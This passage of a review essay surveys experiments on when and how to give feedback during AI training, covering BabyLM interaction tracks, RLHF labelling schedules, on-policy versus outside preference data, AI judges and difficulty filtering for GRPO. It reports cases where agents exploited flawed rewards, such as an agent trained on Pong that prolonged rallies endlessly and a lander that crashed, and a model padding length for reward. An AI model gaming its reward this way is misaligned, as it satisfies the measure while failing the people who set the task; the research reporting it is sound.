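Liu and colleagues also gave their student models minimal-pair tests, which check whether a model gives a higher probability to the correct one of two nearly identical sentences, such as "The dogs in the park are jumping" and "The dog in the park are jumping". None of the parental signals reliably improved the results. Nikolaus and Fourtassi had found the same for clarification requests.

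The method itself can raise these scores. When Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on sentences from the tests, labelled right or wrong, the students' test scores and their own sentences both improved. Parents' reactions evidently contain much less information than these labels about the grammar that the tests cover.

The students may have learned to stick to simple sentences, which would let them make fewer mistakes without knowing any more grammar. The model rewarded for sentence patterns that parents would reuse produced "he is a turtle" and "i am a monkey", which are hard to get wrong, though it also produced the ungrammatical "we are a good boy". Liu and colleagues allowed for sentence length in their analysis, but a sentence can be simple in other ways.

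The tests may also measure the wrong errors. Fourtassi notes that at least 40% of the errors in children's ungrammatical sentences involve leaving out a required element, as in "Need some milk", while the standard tests concentrate on other problems. Feedback can only correct mistakes the learner makes, so a fair test would include those mistakes. Without such a test, the improvement in the students' sentences is evidence of better behaviour but only weak evidence of better grammar.

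Other rewards have had similar limits. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a model on 10 million words of conversation between children and adults. When tested, the model picked a child's actual reply over a random one of the same length 64.3% of the time. DPO, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers, raised this to 68.4% when the better answers were real children's replies, but only to 64.9% when a larger model had written them.

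The researchers also tried four rewards that scored the student's own replies, for instance by their similarity to a larger model's answer or by asking a model for a mark out of five. All four lowered the result, to between 60.6% and 63.7%. With the marks out of five, even the reward began to fall after about 3,000 steps. Neither DPO nor these rewards improved the model on grammar tests. DPO trained the model on almost exactly the skill that the researchers measured, so this isn't a fair test of comparisons against scores.

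Padovani and colleagues mention an experiment by Stöpler and colleagues that is closer to the editor's problem. A student model summarised a passage and earned a reward if a second model correctly answered a question using only the summary. The reward changed how the student wrote, but it didn't improve the student's scores on language tests either.

The competition's results were similar. In the organisers' example for the interaction track, training was split into 20 rounds, and in each round a teacher revised the student's text for grammar, coherence and relevance. Mayer Martins and colleagues found that the resulting model did slightly worse on several tests than one that had only read. Charpentier and colleagues report that, across all entries, scores were generally higher in the main track, where models had no teacher. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the call for the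 next competition, adds that no interaction entry had outperformed the main-track models and announces that interaction will no longer have its own track.

Padovani and colleagues suggest strengthening the reward at some stages of training and weakening it at others, or rewarding different skills at different stages. They did not test this, but it may be the most useful idea in these papers for a trainer who wants to know how feedback should change over time. Their own rewards stayed the same throughout, and they think this may have made the rewards less effective. Ma and colleagues changed the standard, and Salhan and colleagues changed the difficulty of the teacher's language, but both followed a timetable.

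### How much a learner must know before feedback helps

Mayer Martins and colleagues came closest to giving the same feedback to the same learner at different stages. They saved copies of a model after it had read 20, 50, 90, 200, 500 and 900 million words, counting repeats, and gave each copy the same storytelling training. Each copy wrote about 331,000 stories, all beginning "Once upon a time, in a faraway land". A larger model scored every story from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity.

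Leaving aside a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, the reward was

$$R=\frac{1}{1.4}\left[\frac{s_1+s_2+s_3}{9}+0.4\,\frac{L}{100}\right]$$

where $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the three scores and $L$ is the length of the story in tokens, up to 100. A full-length story with top marks earns 1. A full-length story with three zeros still earns $0.4/1.4$, or about 0.29.

The copy that had read only 20 million words gained those 0.29 points and little more. Its stories were longer by the end, but the teacher still scored them near zero. The copies that had read 90 and 200 million words improved most. The copy that had read 900 million words improved less, though it ended with the best stories and relied least on length.

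Feedback was efficient for the copies in the middle. After the course, the 90-million-word copy scored higher than the 500-million-word copy had before it. About a million words of input during the course had improved its stories as much as reading 410 million more words. This comparison leaves out the student's own writing practice, which came to up to about 33 million tokens.

These scores reflect performance under training conditions, because the teacher that judged the final stories had also supplied the rewards, and every story had the same opening. On separate tests, the 900-million-word copy got better at keeping track of where objects were (from 30.3% to 33.1%), which is useful in a story. Its score on a set of language-understanding tasks fell by 0.7 points, and most other results barely changed.

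The most experienced copy gained less, but it started from a higher score and so had less room to improve. It could still learn more, since it rarely scored two out of three for readability. Its smaller gain is therefore not a reason to give good learners less feedback.

The 20-million-word copy failed because its scores didn't show which attempts were better, as happened with the people who swung a lever and nearly always heard "miss". The length bonus added to the problem by letting the weakest copy raise its score through length, which had nothing to do with telling stories.

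Two other experiments hint that a learner needs a minimum level of competence to benefit reliably from feedback. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, students that had read only 0.1 million words often produced strings that weren't words, and the effects of feedback varied widely between runs. The effects were much more consistent for students that had read at least a million words. Salhan and colleagues say that in preliminary work, models trained on fewer than 100 million words struggled to keep up a conversation with the teacher and improved inconsistently, even when they did well on the standard tests.

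The hint is plausible, but the minimum can't be a fixed number of words. One million was enough for learning to avoid sentences that puzzle a parent, while 20 million was too few for stories. Feedback probably starts to help once the learner's attempts differ in ways that affect the feedback. Almost any model that produces words will produce some sentences that are better than others, but it has to know much more before one of its stories deserves a point for coherence.

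The minimum skill a learner needs to benefit from feedback also depends on the form of feedback. Ma and colleagues' student models began with random parameters and still benefited from demonstrations within a few hundred steps, but rewards for their own attempts did almost nothing without demonstrations. This supports starting with demonstrations, as MacGlashan and colleagues suggest for COACH and as RLHF usually does, because a reward can only strengthen behavior the student already produces occasionally.

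A model that has read ten trillion words is far beyond the minimum for children's stories or ordinary summaries, but it can still be below the minimum for a particular task. If the summariser misses the main finding of every 300-page inquiry and the editor gives each attempt zero, her feedback helps it no more than the storytelling teacher's helped the 20-million-word copy. She would then do better to write a few summaries herself as examples.

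## Experiments on when to collect human judgments during AI training

Mayer Martins and colleagues could score every story their student models wrote because another model did the scoring, but human judgments are too expensive for that. A laboratory that can pay for 5,000 comparisons could collect them all before training starts, spread them evenly over training, or save most of them until the learner has improved. Researchers first tried such plans on agents that play video games or control simulated robots. These tasks have a true score, so a program can replace the human judge, and researchers can measure what the agent has learned.

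### When the judgments stop early

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues tried the first version of RLHF on seven Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks. People watched two clips of an agent, each lasting one to two seconds, and picked the one in which better things happened. The reward model and the agent learned at the same time, and each new set of clips showed the agent's latest behavior.

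To test whether the judgments had to continue throughout training, the researchers also trained agents whose reward model learned only from comparisons made at the beginning. A program made these comparisons by picking the clip with the higher true score. The agents performed poorly. In Pong, a table-tennis game, for example, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same rally repeated endlessly.

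Christiano and colleagues explain that an agent reaches different situations as its policy changes, so a reward model trained only on early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, this probably happened as follows:

1. An untrained player misses almost every ball and hardly ever scores, so the early clips show many lost points and very few won ones.
2. The reward model learns from these clips that missing the ball is bad. It gets little evidence that scoring is good.
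3. The policy learns to return every ball. The reward model gives long rallies a high score, because they contain no misses.
4. Nobody compares a rally with a winning shot, so the reward model's mistake remains.

More comparisons at the start would not have helped much, since they would have shown more lost points. Judges can't answer some questions until the learner has improved. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) point out that a judge can say where a robot should move a block only after the robot has learned to grasp one. Similarly, the editor of the bridge reports can't compare two repair recommendations until the model writes some.

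In their main experiments, Christiano and colleagues asked questions less and less often but never stopped. On the robot tasks they collected a quarter of the comparisons before training. After the agent had taken $t$ steps, they collected the rest at a rate proportional to

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{t+2{,}000{,}000}$$

The labeling rate halves by step 2 million and falls to a tenth of its initial value by step 18 million. The researchers wanted a decent reward model from the start, but also enough new labels for it to keep up with the agent. On the Atari games, they trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels so that old labels would not outweigh new ones. They did not compare this schedule with a constant rate.

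The contractors who judged the clips did not keep exactly to the schedule. The researchers blame the agent's irregular progress on one robot task on a contractor who departed from the usual timing. They also suspect that uneven work left some Atari agents with too many labels about a narrow part of the game.

### Many questions early or many questions late

There is also an argument for collecting judgments slowly at first and faster later. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022), a judge compares whole attempts at a task as new attempts keep arriving. An early attempt can be compared in every round, but a late one only in the last few. If the judge answers the same number of questions each round, the early attempts get more than their share of the labels.

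To correct this, the number of questions in each round has to match the number of new pairs. If the agent makes $f$ attempts per round, there are $fb(fb-1)/2$ possible pairs after $b$ rounds. Subtracting the pairs that already existed a round earlier leaves

$$\frac{f^2(2b-1)-f}{2}$$

new ones. With a budget of $k$ questions for $n$ attempts in all, round $b$ should therefore get

$$k_b=k\,\frac{f^2(2b-1)-f}{n(n-1)}$$

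For 600 questions and 200 attempts made in rounds of ten, the formula assigns one question to the first round and 59 to the last. It gives a pair of clumsy early attempts the same weight as a pair of skilled late ones, which may not be the best way to train the reward model.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, tested both kinds of schedule against even spacing. Every agent received the same total number of comparisons, in sessions throughout training, and only the size of the sessions differed:

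- In the even schedule, every session had the same number of questions.
- The decay schedule began with sessions twice that size. They then shrank roughly in proportion to $T/(t+T)$, where $t$ is the number of steps so far and $T$ is the length of one attempt at the task.
- The increase schedule began with sessions half the even size, which grew roughly in proportion to $(T+t)/T$.

At step $3T$, the decay formula gives a quarter of its starting value and the increase formula gives four times its own. The benchmark's tasks include walking on two or four legs and pressing a button with a robot arm. Across ten runs per schedule, in most tasks neither the decay nor the increase schedule gave a large gain over the even schedule, and Lee and colleagues judge both less effective than the even one.

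This is consistent with the Pong result, because all three schedules included questions throughout training. Together, the results suggest that a laboratory has to keep asking questions, but that the exact schedule matters little. The algorithm may also have made timing less important. It had each agent explore on its own before the first question, so even the earliest clips showed varied behaviour. It also rescored all the agent's past behaviour whenever the reward model changed.

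The experiment can't show how the schedules would work with real people, because the judge was a program that always picked the clip with the higher true score. People get tired and bored, and they might find it hard to choose between two robots flailing on the floor, or between two that walk almost equally well. Either difficulty would change the best time to ask. Lee and colleagues found that agents often did much worse when the program gave the wrong answer one time in ten, but they compared the schedules using only the perfect judge. The tasks were also simpler than writing a report. A robot's walking improves gradually, whereas a summariser may suddenly start to write a kind of sentence that nobody has judged.

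The choice of questions mattered more than their timing. On the four-legged robot, agents did better when the judge compared clips on which the reward model was uncertain than when it compared random ones. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) choose a robot's questions based on what it couldn't learn from a person's earlier teaching. In simulation, this beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) found that reward labels helped most along the best routes through a task and at points where the agent could recover from a mistake. An untrained agent rarely follows a good route, which is another reason to keep some labels for later, though Chaudhari and colleagues worked with data they had already collected.

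Bewley and Lecue ran a small test with a real person, who gave about an hour's worth of comparisons in each run. In one task, the agent had to land a spacecraft gently. When all the comparisons came from the first 100 attempts, the agent scored well with the reward model, but its true score then fell. The reward model had learned to reward being close to the ground at any speed, so the spacecraft crashed. In a second run, the same number of comparisons was spread over more of the training. The new reward model penalised falling too fast, and the true score didn't decline. The same thing happened in a maze task. This is weak evidence, because there was one run of each kind and a single participant, who may have judged better the second time, but it comes from a human judge and agrees with the Pong result.

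### How long to wait between questions

In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023), Torne, Balsells and colleagues varied the time between questions for an agent that had to find its way through four simulated rooms. The judge, again a program, compared two places the agent had reached and picked the one closer to the goal. The agent used these answers only to decide where to explore next. It learned from its own movements how to reach each place.

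Agents that got new labels after every attempt needed the fewest steps to succeed but the most labels. Waiting 15, 100 or 500 attempts between labelling sessions reduced the number of labels but increased the number of steps. The best interval therefore depends on whether attempts or labels are harder to obtain. A physical robot may take minutes over each attempt, which favours frequent sessions. A language model writes a summary in seconds, but an editor needs much longer to check it against the report, which favours fewer sessions.

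Each session can also be small. Agents learned much more slowly with one comparison per session than with five, but about as quickly with five as with 20 or 100, apparently because further answers about the same stage of learning added little. An editor who plans to judge 100 summaries might therefore get more from judging five in each of 20 sessions, spread over the training, than from judging all 100 in one session.

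Torne and colleagues also stopped collecting human judgments at various points. The agents still reached the goal, though they took longer if the judgments stopped earlier. Outdated judgments did less harm here than in Pong because they only guided the agent's exploration. In Pong, the reward model also determined what counted as good play, so the policy learned its mistakes. The reward model has the same role in RLHF for language models.

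All of these schedules depend on elapsed training time. Lee and colleagues suggested trying one that adapts to the learner, and Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025) tested a simple version in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated robot arm had to grasp a cube, and it got help only if its performance had dropped by a set amount or had not improved for a set number of steps. The helper corrected the arm by choosing its next action. The arm had to wait after each request before making another, and the total number of requests was limited.

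| When the arm got help | Success rate | Share of allowed requests used | Requests per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 0 |
| Always | 100% | 26.6% | 1.33 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 0.63 |
| When progress stalled | 100% | 13.2% | 0.66 |

Asking for help only when progress stalled halved the amount of help without lowering the success rate, but so did asking at random. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H say that learning was faster and steadier with their method than with random asking. They also acknowledge that the task was so easy that almost any moment was a good one to ask. The result therefore supports asking less often but gives little support for waiting until progress stalls. Similarly, *Random Is Hard to Beat* found that, for language models, carefully chosen comparisons were hardly better than random ones.

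A stall may also have a cause that feedback can't fix. A summariser might stop improving because the longest reports don't fit into its input, and asking the editor for more comparisons would waste her time. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* instead penalises the learner for each question and has it ask only when its two best options look almost equally good. This 2025 work reports only preliminary results.

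The number of questions needed also depends on the reward model's earlier training. Hejna and Sadigh trained a reward model on ten robot tasks and then adapted it to six new ones, with a constant number of questions in each session. It needed about a twentieth as many comparisons as the algorithm in B-Pref, and agents succeeded nearly every time on almost all the tasks. A person can answer that few questions. In trials with a real user, learning to close a window took 64 comparisons and learning to close a door took 100. The reduction depended on 1.5 million comparisons from the earlier tasks, which a program could compute because those tasks had known rewards.

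The policy in these experiments started each new task untrained, but it needed fewer human judgments because the reward model had been trained on earlier tasks. Likewise, a firm that has trained a reward model on bridge reports may need few new comparisons to start on tunnel reports, even if its summariser has never been trained on them.

### Fresh judgments for language models

Developers of language models usually choose between a fixed dataset of comparisons and on-policy feedback. A fixed dataset is cheap because anyone can reuse it and nobody has to judge new answers during training. But its answers come from other models or an earlier version of the same one. Many developers compromise by collecting feedback in rounds, as Stiennon and colleagues did with their summaries. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) lists Claude and the Llama models among the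 systems for which this has worked.

The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes an experiment by Tang and colleagues that compared training on fixed and fresh data. Models trained on fresh answers won more comparisons. Models trained on the fixed dataset were better at telling which of two answers was preferable but worse at writing good ones. Larger models showed the same gap. A summariser could therefore recognise good summaries and still write poor ones, so a laboratory that wants to know whether old comparisons are still enough should test what the model writes.

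*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of collecting up to 200,000 judgments for a model with nine billion parameters. The prompts covered writing, coding, summarising and other common tasks, and each produced one comparison.

1. In offline training, the starting model wrote all the answers. The researchers trained a reward model on the comparisons and then trained the policy.
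2. In periodic training, the latest policy wrote the answers for each round of 25,600 comparisons. After each round, the researchers trained the reward model and the policy again from their starting points, using all the comparisons so far.
3. In online training, they adjusted both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons.
4. The last method was online training that also tracked the reward model's uncertainty and used it to decide which answers to compare.

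With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the last method matched offline training with 200,000. Part of this tenfold reduction comes from choosing better questions, not from timing. Asghari and colleagues also report that periodic training works better with shorter rounds, but shorter rounds require more computation because two models must be trained again each round. Online training avoids this retraining by making small adjustments to the models.

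Frequent adjustments can be unstable, however. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then got much worse. In Asghari and colleagues' method, the training signal for an answer is

$$p-\tfrac{1}{2}+\varepsilon$$

where $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the answer beats its rival, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Without $\varepsilon$, an answer with an even chance of winning has no effect on the policy. With it, the policy becomes slightly more likely to write such an answer again. This small change prevented the collapse, and the researchers did not have to slow the training down.

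They expect that a million comparisons with their method would match a billion with offline training, but this extrapolates far beyond the 200,000 prompts they had for training. A more basic limit is that the comparisons came from a reward model rather than from people. That model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human judgments, also measured the final results, so the method's advantage may partly come from learning the reward model's peculiarities more efficiently. Still, the tenfold difference is large, and the experiment is much closer to how laboratories train language models than the robot experiments are.

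### Outside answers first, the model's own later

Comparisons between a model's own fresh answers aren't always better for training. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five language models with DPO in two rounds. Each round used comparisons either between other models' answers from a fixed dataset or between the model's own answers. An AI judge called PairRM picked the better answer in both cases, so both kinds of data reflected the same preferences. The table shows how often a separate AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers, as a percentage corrected for length.

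| Answers compared | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Outside | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Outside, then outside | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Outside, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| Own, then outside | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
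| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

Llama-3 learned more from its own answers in both rounds. Phi-2 and Qwen2.5, which are much smaller, did better with outside answers regardless of what they had trained on before. Zephyr gained more from outside answers in the first round, but after that round it gained 12.5 points from its own answers and only 3.0 from more outside ones.

Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A weak model rarely writes an answer that the judge would like, so comparing its own answers mostly means comparing bad answers with each other. Varied answers from other models show it what the judge prefers. Once the model often writes good answers itself, comparisons between good answers become more useful. The people who swung a lever and nearly always heard "miss" had much the same problem as the weak model.

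To test this explanation, Sun and colleagues trained Zephyr on a third kind of data, answers written by Llama-3, which were better than the outside answers but less varied. In the first round, training on Llama-3's answers raised Zephyr's score by only 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the outside answers. After a round of outside answers, it raised the score by 8.6 points. Zephyr had not written any of Llama-3's answers, so much of the advantage of its own answers in the second round may have come from their quality. The remaining gap of about four points could come from judging the current policy or from something else.

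They also propose a test for when to switch from outside answers to the model's own. For each prompt, the judge compares each of two answers from the model with each of two from the outside dataset. If the model's answers win more than half of these comparisons, the model trains on its own answers; otherwise it trains on the outside ones. Zephyr won 40% at the start and 66% after a round of training on outside answers, so the test correctly recommended the switch. The test failed once, when Zephyr had trained only on its own answers. Zephyr then won 58%, but outside answers still improved it more.

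This is a form of contingent feedback. The model's stage also depends on the quality of the outside dataset. The same model could be in the first stage when the dataset is excellent and in the second when it is mediocre. An editor could run a small version of the test by comparing the model's summaries with ones from the firm's archive. As long as she usually prefers the archived summaries, she can expect comparisons between them to help more than comparisons between the model's own summaries.

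The evidence for always training on outside answers first is weaker than the two-stage account suggests. Only one of the five models moved from the first stage to the second during the experiment. Llama-3 did best by skipping the outside answers, and Pythia's scores were too low for the differences to mean much. When the researchers repeated the sequence on Llama-3 with a different training method, SLiC-HF, its score fell from 28.9 after training on outside answers to 12.7 after training on its own, so an abrupt change of data can apparently make a model worse.

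A laboratory could instead use both kinds of data at once. Li and Khashabi (*SIMPLEMIX*, 2025) trained two eight-billion-parameter models on each source alone, with the same number of comparisons from each, or on an equal mixture of the two. The results below are again percentages from the same kind of test.

| Answers compared | Tulu 3, first dataset | Tulu 3, second dataset | Llama 3.1, first dataset | Llama 3.1, second dataset |
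|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.5 | 8.5 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| Outside | 14.2 | 14.7 | 27.9 | 24.8 |
| Own | 15.2 | 15.3 | 27.3 | 25.1 |
| Half of each | 20.6 | 21.1 | 29.4 | 29.1 |

The mixture gave the best results every time. The two pure sources were almost equal, but the type of task made a difference. For Llama 3.1, training on its own answers gave better results than training on outside answers in mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (by 7.0), but worse results in creative writing (by 2.9) and personal recommendations (by 3.3). Li and Khashabi suggest that outside answers add variety, which helps when a question has many good answers. A bridge summary resembles both kinds of task, since it must report the damage correctly but an editor could accept many ways of describing it.

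Li and Khashabi had the starting model write all of its own answers before training, so these answers became outdated as the model improved. That may be why using the model's own answers had so little advantage. The experiment also can't show whether the proportions should change over time, because they mixed the data from the start. A laboratory could combine the two ideas by starting with mostly outside comparisons and raising the share of fresh comparisons as the model wins more often. This seems safer than a sudden switch, but neither experiment tested it.

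### Replacing the human judge

Most of these results come from programs standing in for human judges. In studies that compared the two, neither was always better. On Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, a person's label ranged from half as useful as a program's to equally useful. On most of the Atari games, people's labels were about as useful as the same number of labels from the program or slightly less so, and often achieved about what the program did with 40% fewer labels.

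In a racing game, the agent learned better from human judgments than from the program's. The game's score counts only cars the player has overtaken, but human judges also gave credit for catching up. Torne and colleagues had 109 people from 13 countries give 2,678 labels for a simulated kitchen task, and the agent learned better from these than from a program's labels. They suspect that the program's formula for progress was too crude.

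A replacement judge can make some mistakes before training suffers. When four people trained a simulated arm with Hejna and Sadigh's method, the results stayed good as long as a person's choices agreed with the true reward at least about 75% of the time. This threshold probably depends on the task and the algorithm, since one wrong answer in ten was enough to hurt the results in B-Pref.

For language models there is usually no true score to compare a judge with. Li and Khashabi, like Sun and colleagues, used some AI judges to label the training data and other AI judges to measure the results. This let them change the data while keeping the judge's preferences constant, which is hard to do with people. But their results show only which data bring a model closer to what AI judges prefer. People might disagree with those judges more about a strong model's answers than about a weak one's, which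 would change the best time to switch.

AI judges make fresh feedback much cheaper. Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 5,000 human labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing in an Atari run. Each of those labels took a few seconds. An engineer may need hours to check two summaries against a 300-page inquiry, so a firm has a strong reason to let a model make most of the comparisons and send her only some of them.

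The rule in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge*, which forwards only the uncertain pairs, could determine which pairs she sees. But none of the experiments above divided comparisons between people and an AI judge, so they don't show how much human work this would save or how it would affect the policy.

The rule would also miss pairs on which the AI judge is confident but wrong. The firm could catch some of these by also giving the editor a random sample. Suppose she judges 200 random pairs in the first month and disagrees with the AI judge on 5% of them. If she disagrees on 20% six months later, the AI judge has become worse at predicting her preferences for the summaries the model now writes. She should then make more of the comparisons herself, even if the summaries have improved.

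## Experiments on matching task difficulty to the learner

A trainer also has to decide which tasks the learner attempts. If a model gets full marks every time, the feedback doesn't distinguish one attempt from another. The storytelling model that scored zero on nearly every story had the same problem. Researchers have studied task choice mostly with mathematics problems, where a program can easily mark thousands of answers.

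### Why very easy and very hard tasks teach little

Suppose the only feedback is pass or fail, and the pass rate is $p$. Two independent attempts get different marks with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

This is highest at $p=0.5$, where half of all pairs differ.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts. If $r_i$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, attempt $i$ gets the advantage

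$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{average of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

This is like marking for improvement, with the group's average as the learner's usual level. If two of eight attempts pass, each pass gets +1.73 and each fail −0.58, so training makes the passing answers more likely. If all eight get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. The probability of this is

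$$p^8+(1-p)^8$$

| Pass rate | Two attempts get different marks | Eight attempts all get the same mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 92% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 66% |
| 25% | 37.5% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.8% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 10% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 66% |

Two thirds of the groups are wasted at a pass rate of either 5% or 95%. Larger groups reduce this share, but 44% are still wasted with 16 attempts per group.

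Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, offer a more general argument for tasks of middling difficulty. They state a lower bound on the distance, measured as a KL divergence, between the current policy and the best policy that the penalty for straying allows. The bound is $p(1-p)/2\beta^2$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, and it also peaks when $p$ is 50%.

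However, the inequality is wrong. At $p=0.5$ the exact distance is $\log\cosh(1/2\beta)$, which is always smaller than the supposed minimum of $1/8\beta^2$. The formula is a good approximation only when the penalty is heavy. With a light penalty, the distance peaks at a lower pass rate, about 10% if $\beta$ is 0.1. The theory is therefore a reason to avoid tasks that the model always or never solves, but it doesn't show that 50% is the best pass rate.

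Very easy tasks are useless only to methods that learn from the contrast between passes and fails. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes methods that build their training signal from one of the model's own successful attempts. These methods can still use a task when all eight attempts in a group pass, but not when all eight fail.

### The 85% rule

A well-known rule recommends a success rate of 85%. It comes from Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, who studied learners that sort things into two classes, such as whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. They made three assumptions:

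1. Each example contains evidence of strength $\Delta$ for the right answer. Easier examples have a larger $\Delta$.
2. The learner perceives this evidence with random noise, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. It answers wrongly when the noise outweighs the evidence.
3. Learning reduces the noise through gradient descent, which means small adjustments in the direction that lowers the error rate fastest.

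The error rate is then $\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. If $k=1/\sigma$ is the learner's precision, a small gain in precision reduces errors at the rate

$$\Delta\,\varphi(k\Delta)$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve. If an example contains no evidence, $\Delta$ is zero and greater precision doesn't help. If the example is very easy, $\varphi$ is close to zero because the learner hardly ever gets it wrong. The product is largest when $\Delta=\sigma$, which gives an error rate of $\Phi(-1)$, or 15.87%.

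The best error rate stays the same as the learner improves, so the examples must become harder to maintain it. In theory, precision then grows with the square root of training time. If the difficulty never changes, precision grows far more slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of time.

The rule differs from the 50% target because a learner choosing between two classes can be right half the time by guessing. A random answer to a mathematics problem would almost never be correct, so a model that solves one half the time is not guessing. Being told "wrong" also gives the two-class learner the right answer, but it doesn't show a model which of many possible errors made its proof fail.

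Wilson and colleagues tested the rule on simulated learners, including a small network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even, or as small or large. The network's final accuracy was highest when it got about 85% of its training examples right, and about ten percentage points lower at the worst difficulty setting.

The 85% figure depends on the noise following a bell curve, though. Two other kinds of noise give 82% and 75%. By the model's formula, learning at 75% accuracy is also still 89% as fast as at the optimum. Wilson and colleagues leave tasks with more than two possible answers to future work, so the rule is no reason for an editor to aim for 85% of a model's summaries to pass.

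### Choosing tasks by the current pass rate

The simplest way to avoid wasted groups is to discard them and try more tasks until the batch is full. *DAPO* (2025) proposed this method, called dynamic sampling. As the model improved, it solved more of its training problems on every attempt, so an unfiltered batch contained fewer useful ones. With dynamic sampling, the model reached the same performance sooner. According to *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), this step contributes more to DAPO's accuracy gain over GRPO than any other part, but makes too little use of the rare correct answers to hard problems.

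Bae and colleagues tested stricter filters. Their three-billion-parameter model attempted each problem 16 times, and they trained it only on problems whose current pass rate fell within a chosen range. The table shows the average score on five mathematics tests.

| Problems used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3 |
| Pass rate above 0% and below 100% | 27.3 |
| 10% to 90% | 28.4 |
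| 20% to 80% | 29.8 |
| 30% to 70% | 30.1 |
| 40% to 60% | 29.9 |
| Only hard or only easy problems removed (six versions) | 23.8 to 25.9 |

For a model with seven billion parameters, the 30–70% filter raised the average from 39.6 to 41.8. Small differences in the table mean little, because one test had so few problems that a single answer could move the average by 0.7 points. Removing only one kind of problem did worse than no filter. This may also be due to chance, but Bae and colleagues suggest that training needs a balance between rewarding good attempts and penalising bad ones.

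The experiment also tested selecting the problems once, before training. When the researchers did this with the 20–80% range, using the pass rates of either the starting model or a larger one, scores were between 26.3 and 28.4, compared with 29.8 when they updated the selection throughout training.

Problems the model has mastered give it no training signal, but the method still rechecks them. It keeps returning to the problems it has tried least often, so a problem that the model has begun to get wrong can re-enter training.

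That checking costs computation. With filtering, the model overtook the best result of ordinary GRPO in less than half as many updates. The 40–60% filter needed the fewest updates but discarded so many attempts that training took longer overall. On average, getting at least one pass and one fail takes

$$\frac1p+\frac1{1-p}-1$$

attempts. This is three at a pass rate of 50%, about ten at 10% and a hundred at 1%. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that published counts of training steps usually leave out this extra sampling, which can multiply the work by about five.

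If a laboratory has to choose its training problems once, in advance, harder ones may be better. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, studied how to choose when only a limited number of problems can be prepared. Training on the 10% that the starting model failed most often produced gains of up to 47%, compared with 3–15% for easy problems. The model soon solved the easy problems every time, but it kept solving the hard ones on some attempts and failing on others. This fits with the results on filtering, since a problem that the model solves 20% of the time at first can reach a 50% success rate as the model improves.

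### Problems in order of difficulty, and problems a model sets itself

*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) compared random order with easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed schedules for training language models, and found that none had a consistent advantage. This does not support the common expectation that learners do best if they start with easy problems and work up. The study trained six models on arithmetic and logic puzzles whose difficulty could be set exactly, and gave every model the same number of updates. The result held whether the models learned by reinforcement or by imitating worked solutions.

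In one experiment, a model with one billion parameters trained on problems that took one to five steps of reasoning. Before training, it solved 3% of problems with eleven or more steps. It solved 27% after training on the shorter problems in random order and 28% after training on them from easy to hard.

This agrees with the experiment in which it made no difference whether a teacher's language grew harder or easier. In both experiments, the order followed a timetable rather than the learner's pass rate. A random mixture also usually contains some problems of useful difficulty, so ordering them may have offered little benefit. Mordig and colleagues used synthetic puzzles and medium-sized models. They note that a good order might still speed up learning without changing the final result.

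A fixed set of problems eventually becomes too easy, so some researchers have models write new ones. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) describes R-Zero, in which a challenger model writes questions for a solver model. Training alternates between the two, so the questions become harder as the solver improves. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) gives the challenger's reward as

$$1-2\left|q-\tfrac12\right|$$

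where $q$ is the share of the solver's attempts that give its most common answer. The reward is 1 if half of them agree and 0 if all of them do.

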